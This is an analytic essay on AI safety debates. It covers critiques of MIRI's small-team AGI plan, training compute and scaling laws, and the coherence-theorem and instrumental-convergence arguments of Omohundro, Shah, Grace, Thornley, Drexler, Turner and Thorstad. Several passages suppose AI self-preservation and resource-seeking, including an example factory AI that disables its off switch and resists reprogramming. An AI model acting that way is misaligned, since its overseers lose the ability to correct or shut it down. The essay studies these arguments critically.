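Wei Dai's argument about confidence is stronger. An AI design may have hidden flaws that its makers don't know to look for. Suppose, using invented figures, that a design has 20 such flaws, each fatal, and that the team has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. A real team would be worse off, because it would not know how many flaws there were. Wei Dai compares the problem with cryptography, where researchers have found false assumptions in security proofs years after the proofs were published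 for everyone to check. A small team working fast and in secret would have had a much harder problem and far less scrutiny. A cautious team would never have switched the system on, so the plan could only have produced a working AGI if the team was reckless.

Another commenter replied that a team can try to solve alignment and not build anything if it fails. MIRI did turn to other work when alignment proved too hard. The reply is a good defence of the research, which could have helped other developers, but it leaves open how a small team would know it had succeeded.

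A team might also switch on a system it did not fully trust because the alternative looked worse. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky warned against comparing risks carelessly. Holding out for a 5% chance of complete safety, when the other outcome is a 90% risk of extinction, carries an overall risk of 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, which is much worse than accepting a 20% risk. By the same reasoning, the team in the example should go ahead despite its 64% chance of a fatal flaw if it is sure that a rival is about to launch a system with a 90% chance of one. But a team is poorly placed to compare its own risk with a rival's. As Wei Dai remarks, people tend to think of themselves as careful and of others as reckless, and if several teams think this way, they will all launch.

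The plan also raised the question of consent. Wei Dai thinks that most of the world, had it known, would not have trusted MIRI or any similar group to carry out the plan. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this complaint. He answered the question of who he was to decide what counts as friendly with "Absolutely nobody!", and explained that a mature Friendly AI would give its programmers' morality no more weight than anyone else's. His answer addressed whose values the AI would follow if everything went well, but not who had agreed to take the risk that it would go badly.

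Byrnes accepted most of these criticisms but argued that they applied to other plans too. An international project modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory, would also have to make contested philosophical choices, overlook hidden problems, and leave a few people with enormous power. It would probably still impose the risk on a world that did not want it, and if it waited for everyone's agreement, someone else would build AGI in the meantime. Byrnes had understood MIRI's case to be that its plan was very bad but every other plan was worse, so listing the plan's faults could not refute it.

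He was right that Wei Dai needed an alternative. Wei Dai had one, which was to delay AI while using cloning or embryo selection to raise a generation of exceptionally able researchers. Byrnes thought more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI as well as safe AI, since most of today's geniuses don't work on safety. But he was less convincing about consent. He conceded that an international project would follow a better procedure but argued that it would not lead to a better result, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks people have a right to be asked.

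His claim that someone else would build AGI anyway also rests on his stated premise that superintelligence needs ideas and not much computing power. If that is true, a ban has to cover every clever person with a computer, and delay can achieve little. If AGI takes enormous quantities of specialised hardware, few organisations can build it and governments can find them. Delay is then a much more serious alternative to the plan, and MIRI is a much less likely builder.

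## What the cost of training did to the small-team assumption, 2012–2026

From 2012, progress in AI came to depend on enormous quantities of specialised hardware. Nearly all of that progress came from deep learning, which trains a many-layered neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data. Researchers found that the same designs kept improving as they made the networks bigger and trained them on more data. A small team could still have a good idea, but could no longer afford the hardware to test it at full size.

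### What a scaling law says

Scaling laws quantify this improvement. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and its error measures how bad its predictions are. In the simplest version of the law, the error is proportional to C to the power of −b, where C is the training compute and b is a constant that researchers estimate by training models of different sizes. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI estimated that b was about 0.05 for language models. At that value, ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10 to the power of −0.05, which reduces it by about 11%. Halving the error takes 2 to the power of 20, or about a million, times as much compute.

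Improvement from scaling is dependable but soon gets very expensive. A company can tell its investors roughly how much the next tenfold increase in computing power will reduce the error, but it then has to obtain that computing power. The scaling law predicts error rather than particular abilities, so nobody can use it to calculate how much computing power AGI would take.

Finding better training methods became expensive too. Until 2022, developers of large language models (LLMs) got the balance between model size and amount of data wrong. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted partly because finding it took a series of very large training runs. A few theorists with ordinary computers could not have done those runs.

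### A billion times more compute

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning famous. The training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, was for xAI's Grok 4 and took about a billion times as many. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

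| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training. Epoch AI inferred its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is consistent with anything from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Even a tenfold error would be small compared with the billionfold rise in training compute.

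According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the cost of large training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year until the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about half of which went to chips. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows the record cost of a single run rising roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

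Teams grew as well. In 2022, Paul Christiano wrote that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008. Another commenter replied that nine able people could probably build a leading system within two years, and that AI coding tools might soon let a small team make faster progress than a large one. Christiano pointed out that companies were selling those tools to everyone. He estimated that well under ten people had built GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI listed about 290 contributors to GPT-4 when it came out in 2023, and the other commenter accepted this as evidence against small teams.

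In a discussion published in 2021, Yudkowsky called it "very unpleasantly surprising" how little complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and how fast such systems improved with more compute. He had thought that rapid gains would require AI to improve itself, but could now imagine developers scaling a system to human level or beyond without that. He still did not think Hanson had won their debate, because he thought reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own had been.

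He had a point about complexity, since one simple design turned out to do a great deal. But if a design improves mainly by using more hardware, whoever can buy the hardware has the advantage. Yudkowsky came close to saying so in 2017, when he praised the simplicity of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. One possible explanation he gave for why nobody else could build it was that Google, DeepMind's owner, had chips that other people couldn't get.

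### What governments could see

Yudkowsky had pictured a lone hacker building AGI in a basement. A modern training run could not be hidden there, because it needs thousands of chips, a large building and a great deal of electricity, and only a few firms can pay for one. Governments could therefore restrict chip sales, inspect data centres, or write rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

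A fixed threshold for training compute covers more models every year. GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than 30 others had reached its scale by 2025. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators who keep the same threshold will have more and more developers to supervise, while those who raise it will exempt models as powerful as the ones that seemed dangerous a few years earlier.

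### Byrnes and the brain in a basement

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like a brain, thinks people dropped the small-team assumption too soon. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he accepts that language models need huge data centres, but he expects them to fall short of AGI and a far more efficient kind of AI to replace them. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance instead expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence.

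Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a rather small genome, so the design cannot be too complicated. Like Yudkowsky in his debate with Hanson, he also stresses that people, with brains not very different from a chimpanzee's, developed farming, science and rockets, which their ancestors never needed on the African savannah. He concludes that there is a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning that nobody has worked out yet.

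He guesses, based on his views about what the brain computes, that an AI of this kind could learn to think at human level and speed on about one consumer graphics card. Its training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP if GPT-4 is the comparison.

He also expects the final stage to be short. Going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

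The difference comes from how the systems learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. This makes them useful early, but Byrnes thinks it also limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games, and would be unimpressive for a long time. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, its developers would have solved almost all the hard problems, and they could take it past human level by making it larger and faster and running many copies.

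If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Knowing the location of every large data centre would then help only a little. Researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results would already have done the dangerous work, and he thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate them that the idea isn't worth discussing. He expects the new kind of AI in perhaps 5 to 25 years.

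### Would the large developers get there first?

Byrnes's argument depends on language models stalling short of AGI, which he states as his belief without arguing for it. They have not stalled so far. According to Epoch AI (2026), the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Progress might still stall at a higher level of capability.

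Another objection is that someone would probably have found such a powerful method by now if it existed. Byrnes concedes that simple, very profitable ideas rarely go unnoticed for years, but mentions wheels on suitcases as an exception. That example is weak because nobody was spending billions of dollars on better suitcases. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is more persuasive, since mathematicians have tried to prove it since 1859 and the eventual proof may still be elegant.

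Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a more damaging objection in the comments. He argued that someone will have an inefficient version of the new method before anyone has an efficient one, and that the inefficient version will need a lot of compute to do anything impressive, which the large developers have. Greenblatt expects somebody to automate big parts of AI research on a large cluster of chips more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, a small team would probably not be the first to benefit.

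Greenblatt added that developers could combine early versions of the method with language models, or train them partly by imitation, so that the resulting systems' abilities would grow more gradually. Byrnes replied that imitation would interfere with learning. He gave the example of a person who hears something she doesn't understand and asks what it means, and who would learn less if she automatically repeated the words. Greenblatt thought that developers would find a way to benefit from human data even if brains do not learn by imitation. He also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero, because he estimated that a program needs 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled human's level at Go to a strongly superhuman one.

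Another argument against a short last stretch comes from evolution, which builds brains through small changes that are each useful. One commenter suggested that the brain's method might therefore consist of, say, 20 innovations, and that a team that had found a few of them might have a weak or very expensive AGI and years of work ahead. Someone else replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, but a modern one copied part by part may do nothing until the last part is in place.

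One commenter gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. The commenter assumed the other groups were not deliberately holding back. The commenter also thought the huge investment in AI was about twice as likely if progress is gradual as if it is sudden. Evidence of that strength would lower a 50% probability of sudden progress to 33%, but a 90% probability only to 82%.

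### How fast old capabilities get cheaper

A small team could also catch up without a new kind of AI, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as developers find better algorithms and data. This is usually called algorithmic progress, and estimates of its speed vary enormously.

Byrnes quotes three estimates of algorithmic progress of about 3 to 4× per year, one of which concerns the cost of running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60× from one analysis of the data and 16× from the median of the same trends. High estimates may partly reflect developers tuning their models to do well on the tests.

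Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after five years. If it falls by a factor of 16 each year, it will be about 5 × 10²⁰. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 600 years to do the larger computation and about eight weeks to do the smaller one. Whether a hobbyist will be able to reproduce Grok 4 in 2030 therefore depends on how fast the requirement falls, which experts cannot estimate to within a factor of ten.

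OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, about 600 times less, or a fall of 2.5 times a year. In Byrnes's rough breakdown, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and better engineering for 2.5. This case favours the low estimates, especially since part of the saving came from hardware.

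Small teams may also gain less from better algorithms than large ones do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested on small models accounted for less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that others in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10. MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gain to innovations that help more as training compute grows.

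The transformer is the main example. It was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design it replaced at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold, but Epoch AI warns that this means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, a team with little hardware can read about the best ideas and still miss most of their benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that governments' attempts to limit algorithmic progress will probably fail unless they also limit compute.

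### Catching up and leading

All these estimates describe how quickly other developers can reach a level that someone has already reached. This can happen fast, as when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less training compute. But followers, unlike leaders, know that the result is possible and can train their own models on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of the training compute, which was possible only because BERT already existed.

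The leader can use the same improved algorithms on far more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the largest training runs grow only that fast, and a small team matches Grok 4 in 2030 with 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the largest run that year would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or a hundred million times as much as the small team's.

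Open models give small teams a better start because anyone can download them without paying for their training. If these models trail the best closed models by four months, a small team starts only four months behind the leaders. But at a growth rate of 5 times a year, the leaders' training compute increases by about 70% in those four months, and the team still needs hardware to improve the model it downloads.

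Hardware alone does not guarantee the lead either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some people suspect it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. So insight still matters, but the rivals found their improvements by using a lot of compute on experiments.

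A project can be dangerous without ever taking the lead. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if better models existed, although the better ones might help people defend themselves. Yudkowsky predicted that any good hacker could eventually build AGI, and he expected the cleverest project to build it first. The falling cost of older capabilities fits the prediction about hackers much better than the one about the cleverest project.

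### False for language models

The small-team assumption is false for the kind of AI that developers build now. Training costs too much, and even at the highest estimated rates of algorithmic progress, a small team could only catch up with old models. People were right to stop planning around small teams and to focus on the firms that own or rent the data centres.

The evidence against a small team is much weaker if the team uses a method nobody has discovered yet, because the cost of training language models does not determine what another method would cost. One of Byrnes's commenters estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, less than a thousandth of what Grok 4's training took, and that this much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025. A small team could afford that. Greenblatt's objection is a good reason to expect a large developer to succeed first, but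 it is only a forecast of how a new method would develop.

The small-team assumption remains unlikely, but it has not been refuted and still deserves some preparation. In Byrnes's scenario, rules about data centres would do little, and there would be almost no time left for research once the new AI looked impressive. The useful preparation is alignment work that does not depend on language models, done before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

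## The utility maximizer as the model of advanced AI: theorems and objections

Alignment work that does not depend on language models needs a general account of how an advanced AI would behave. Early writers used the expected-utility maximizer, a model from economics, and thought mathematics supported this choice.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome. They set out conditions on an agent's preferences, which textbooks now usually present as four axioms.

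| Axiom | What it requires | How an agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | It cannot rank a career in law against one in music |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the lottery is the same | It prefers tea to coffee, but prefers a coin toss between coffee and cake to one between tea and cake |
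| Continuity | If it ranks B between A and C, a small enough risk of C does not make a gamble on A worse than B, and a small enough chance of A does not make a gamble on C better than B | It refuses any risk of death, however tiny, for any gain |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy their axioms if and only if we can describe the agent as maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

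To find the numbers, we give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, we find a gamble between the best and worst that the agent considers equally good. Suppose a traveller likes Japan best and staying at home least, and would be just as happy with a week in Rome as with an 80% chance of Japan and a 20% chance of staying at home. Rome then has a utility of 0.8, and she will not give it up for a coin toss between Japan and home, which averages 0.5.

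Utilities describe an agent compactly. With 1,000 outcomes there are 499,500 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but 1,000 numbers are enough to predict every choice. The agent doesn't have to know the numbers or calculate anything, and the axioms don't limit which outcomes it values. The part of the argument about losing money is not in the theorem and came from elsewhere.

### From the money pump to resource-seeking AI

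Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, then pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. It now has A again but is $3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* includes a version from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone with circular preferences among San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis.

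Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used this kind of reasoning to predict AI behavior. He claimed that a utility function can represent any system's preferences unless the system has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for nothing. He expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and turn them into utility functions, and he expected almost all such systems to protect those functions from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers deliberately counteract it. He also described drives to protect oneself, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

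To see why a maximizer might behave like this, imagine an AI that runs a factory and values each chair it makes at 1 and everything else at 0. It expects to make 1,000 more chairs, but there is a 50% chance that its owners will switch it off before it starts, so its expected utility is 500. Disabling the switch would take as long as making 10 chairs and would guarantee the other 990, so it disables the switch. The calculation would be the same if it made tables or cured diseases. If the owners planned to reprogram it to make tables, it would have a similar reason to stop them, because once reprogrammed it would make no more chairs.

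Yudkowsky defended the mathematical part of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He described a large family of "coherence theorems" that all imply an agent maximizes expected utility if it avoids needless losses.

Bostrom generalized Omohundro's drives into the instrumental convergence thesis. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) lists Bostrom's convergent subgoals as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky making a similar point in about 1990, when he said that a machine that only wanted to play the best possible game of chess might turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware.

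### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that anything an agent does maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a function that gives a utility of 1 to the exact history of the world in which it twitches as it does, and 0 to every other history. This does not imply that the robot will seize resources to keep itself running, because if it breaks down tomorrow, the history with a utility of 1 is the one that includes the breakdown.

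The same trick works on the money pump. An agent that pays $3 to go from A back to A looks foolish if it cares only about what it owns at the end, but it might value the sequence of swaps. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. The axioms allow preferences about whole histories as well as about the state of things at one moment, so coherence alone does not rule out any behaviour.

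Shah also considered a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything perfectly. Most of the axioms would be irrelevant there, and the theorem would amount to little more than transitivity, meaning that a machine which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If AI is dangerous, it should still be dangerous in such a world, but nobody could seriously claim to derive human extinction from transitivity alone.

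Shah concluded that the real premise in these arguments is goal-directedness, which he deliberately left as an intuitive idea. Roughly, a goal-directed system acts to bring about certain results and will find other ways to do so if people block it. Shah thought people might well build such systems, but he objected that writers and their readers had treated goal-directedness as a consequence of the mathematics.

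Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, agreed with Shah's logic but did not think Yudkowsky had made the mistake. She read him as claiming that *if* an agent is goal-directed, then expected-utility maximization is the right way to model it. She admitted that this claim has little content without further restrictions on the utility function. She expected powerful AI to be goal-directed for a different reason, namely that defending the world against misaligned AI would require sophisticated long-term plans, and the ability to make such plans is almost by definition goal-directedness.

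Shah answered that a system can plan without being goal-directed. Google Maps plans routes, but it does not try to stop anyone from switching it off. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works only inside a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own model and discover that resources are useful. She is right that Google Maps is too simple an example to settle the question. However, an AI could know that resources are useful for a plan without wanting to carry it out, and it could hand the plan to a person and stop. Kosoy thought this would make little difference if the person followed a plan they could not understand.

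Kosoy's reading of Yudkowsky also fits Omohundro, who defined an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Because this definition already includes goals, the money pump argument cannot prove that AI will have them.

Others tried to defend more of the original argument. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a writer who posts as Brangus proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as a maximizer. A chess program meets this test because asking which move would help it win is easier than working through its code. The test excludes the twitching robot, since it is easier just to predict another twitch. Shah replied that many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet they needn't fear that the laptops will take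 over the world. Another commenter noted that the test is of little use in advance, since anyone who could calculate a new system's behaviour well enough to apply the test could check directly whether the system would deceive people.

A later commenter argued that training would remove any preference for going in circles, because reinforcement learning rewards results and a system that wastes energy this way will score badly. This is a good reason to expect some AI systems to care about results, but it depends on how developers train AI and does not follow from the axioms. As someone pointed out in reply, the argument must show both that outcomes matter to the agent and what a competent agent would then do. Yudkowsky's theorems help only with the second part.

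### Coherence as a pressure

Grace thought Shah had expected too much of the theorem, because a consideration can make a behaviour less likely without making it impossible. The twitching robot could in principle want exactly its own history of twitches, but hardly any real system would want that.

She also distinguished looking coherent from being coherent. In her example, an assistant bot buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with added morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence first. But if the bot wants a good membership and wants to save money, it has failed by its own standards, and both it and its designers have a reason to change it. Bots that waste less money may also drive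 it out of the market.

Grace expected such changes to make systems more goal-directed. A system that values a red ball at anything from 10 to 15 blue balls will probably settle on a figure such as 12, and is much less likely to come to want one particular sequence of red and blue balls. Once it stops working against itself, it will also pursue its aims more effectively, much as a company achieves more when it stops replacing its chief executive and reversing its plans.

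Grace did not know how strong this pressure toward coherence is, and humans are evidence that it can be weak. In an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, choosing the riskier option means trading an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, and the remaining 89% is the same either way, so no utility function fits both choices. As Grace remarks, humans have remained incoherent in this way for hundreds of thousands of years.

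AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by Grace, lists conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to be worth avoiding. It must also regard the losses as a reason to change. An agent with circular preferences might instead conclude that paying $3 was worthwhile, because it approved of each swap.

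Grace's reply works best for a system that already has something like preferences about results, so it doesn't explain where goals come from. It restores a weaker version of the old claim, that an AI that starts with muddled goals will tend to pursue them less wastefully as it improves.

### Thornley and incomplete preferences

Shah had accepted that advanced agents would satisfy the axioms but denied that this told us much. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley questioned whether such agents would satisfy the axioms. AI safety writers had said for about fifteen years that coherence theorems show that any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to sure losses. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none shows this.

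Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the axioms to utilities and doesn't concern losses. The same is true of a later theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which also derives the agent's probabilities. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that certain agents must maximize expected utility or do worse than they could have, but it assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive.

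Thornley concentrated on completeness. An agent may have no preference between two things because it values them exactly equally, or because it cannot rank them. We can tell which by making one of them slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first once it contains $11. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this inability to rank a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

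A gap also seems to expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose an agent has the egg and a trader offers to swap it for the album. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and $1. Adding the dollar doesn't give the agent a preference, so it may accept again, and it ends up with the egg it started with and $1 less. But unlike the agent with circular preferences, it could have refused either swap without going against its preferences.

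The agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When it accepts the album, it turns down the egg. The egg minus $1 is worse than the egg, so the agent refuses the second swap and keeps the album. Refusing does not leave it worse off by its own standards, because it did not prefer the egg minus $1 to the album.

The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose an agent has given up A and must now choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the rule excludes B because B is worse than A. C is worse than B, so by transitivity it is also worse than A. Both options are therefore worse than A, and an agent that saw them coming would have kept A. An agent that does not know what is coming may lose money,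 but its ignorance is to blame rather than its preferences.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but three of them assume the fourth axiom, completeness. His argument for completeness relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still obtain. Thornley's rule violates this principle, because an agent choosing between the album and the egg minus $1 must consider that it earlier turned down the egg. Thornley answered that the AI argument is a prediction about what advanced AI will do, and that a clever agent has good reason to remember past offers if doing so saves it money.

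Shah objected to Thornley's claim that there are "no coherence theorems", arguing that every theorem has premises and that people leave some of them out when they describe it in ordinary English. But he and Thornley agreed that an agent with complete preferences that avoids needless losses can always be represented as a maximizer. They still disagreed about whether advanced AI will have complete preferences, and whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake by not mentioning the completeness assumption.

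One critic found completeness quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, useful system without it. Someone suggested a market, whose traders' differing preferences do not combine into a single complete ranking, and the critic accepted this as a great example. Other commenters pointed out that ranking everything takes time and computing power. An agent that hurriedly filled the gaps in its ranking might end up with circular preferences, which would make it easier to exploit.

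The critic who accepted the market example suspected that such systems would look more like maximizers once they traded over time. Thornley's rule may have a similar effect. An agent that has chosen the album over the egg will then refuse the egg minus $1, as if it preferred the album. Each refusal can narrow the agent's gaps, so after many choices it may be hard to tell from a maximizer. But it need not start as one, and designers might use the gaps. For example, an AI with a gap between running for longer and shutting down would have no preference that would lead it to spend resources on preventing a shutdown.

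### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler doubted that the most useful AI would be an agent with wide-ranging goals. He proposed that developers could provide superintelligent abilities through many AI services, each performing a limited task. One service might translate books, another might design engines, and others might develop new services. He called this arrangement comprehensive AI services.

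A translation service takes in a sentence and returns a translation. Making it more intelligent may improve the translation but does not give it goals beyond translating. It could satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without being dangerous, since even a system that does nothing satisfies them. So does a system that acts only once, because it makes no second choice that could be inconsistent with the first.

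Drexler also used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit another of Bostrom's ideas, instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a highly intelligent system could have the goal of translating one sentence in the next second. Acquiring a factory would only slow it down. Instrumental convergence therefore applies to agents whose goals concern the longer-term future. Many services like this translator also would not necessarily add up to one large agent. Some could propose plans while others criticized them, and Drexler thought collusion would be fragile if the systems had different information and different jobs.

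He expected strong optimization to keep services narrow, because unneeded abilities cost money. He compared them to racing cars, which cannot carry a busload of passengers, and predicted that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. But training one large model on almost everything worked better than he expected, and a single language model can now translate a letter and plan a journey.

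Drexler's distinction between broad ability and broad goals holds up better. A general model that translates one letter and stops is still performing a bounded task. But customers also pay for systems that work for hours with little supervision, and Drexler acknowledged that people could combine services into agents or use them for open-ended aims such as making as much money as possible. He showed that powerful AI need not consist of agents with far-reaching goals, but he could not rule out that developers would build them.

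### How much power would an AI seek?

Even if developers do build goal-directed agents, Bostrom's thesis needs more support than he gave it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three easily confused claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would probably pursue power, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The chair-making AI had no such concerns only because the example gave it a single goal.

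In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize power-seeking mathematically. For example, suppose a patient agent must choose whether to spend the rest of its existence switched off, in a left-hand room or in a right-hand room. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six different orders. Being off has the highest value in only two of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With nine rooms, it would avoid shutdown in 90% of the orders. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result, that for most ways of assigning values to states, it is optimal to keep more options open. They conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

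Thorstad replaces the off state with a "Dreamland", a large set of connected states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. If there are eight dream states and two rooms, a dream state ranks first in 80% of the possible preference orderings. Turner and colleagues' reasoning would then imply that most agents would go to Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to avoid. One could reply that a clever agent would see that the eight dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply, but accepting it means abandoning the method of counting states, which Turner and colleagues used to reach their conclusion about shutdown.

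He also argues that counting value functions tells us little about a particular agent. A man who can help an old lady across the road could also rob, blackmail or murder her. If we randomly shuffle the values he gives these four outcomes, a crime ranks highest three times out of four, but he is not 75% likely to commit one. Neither his upbringing nor an AI's developers assign values at random. Garfinkel made much the same point with his example of aeroplane windows.

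Thorstad is less persuasive about the values that AI will have. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were superintelligent and its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against stories in which a superintelligence takes an instruction absurdly literally. It is weak evidence about what a system would do under pressure to succeed, since a system can know what people want without acting on it.

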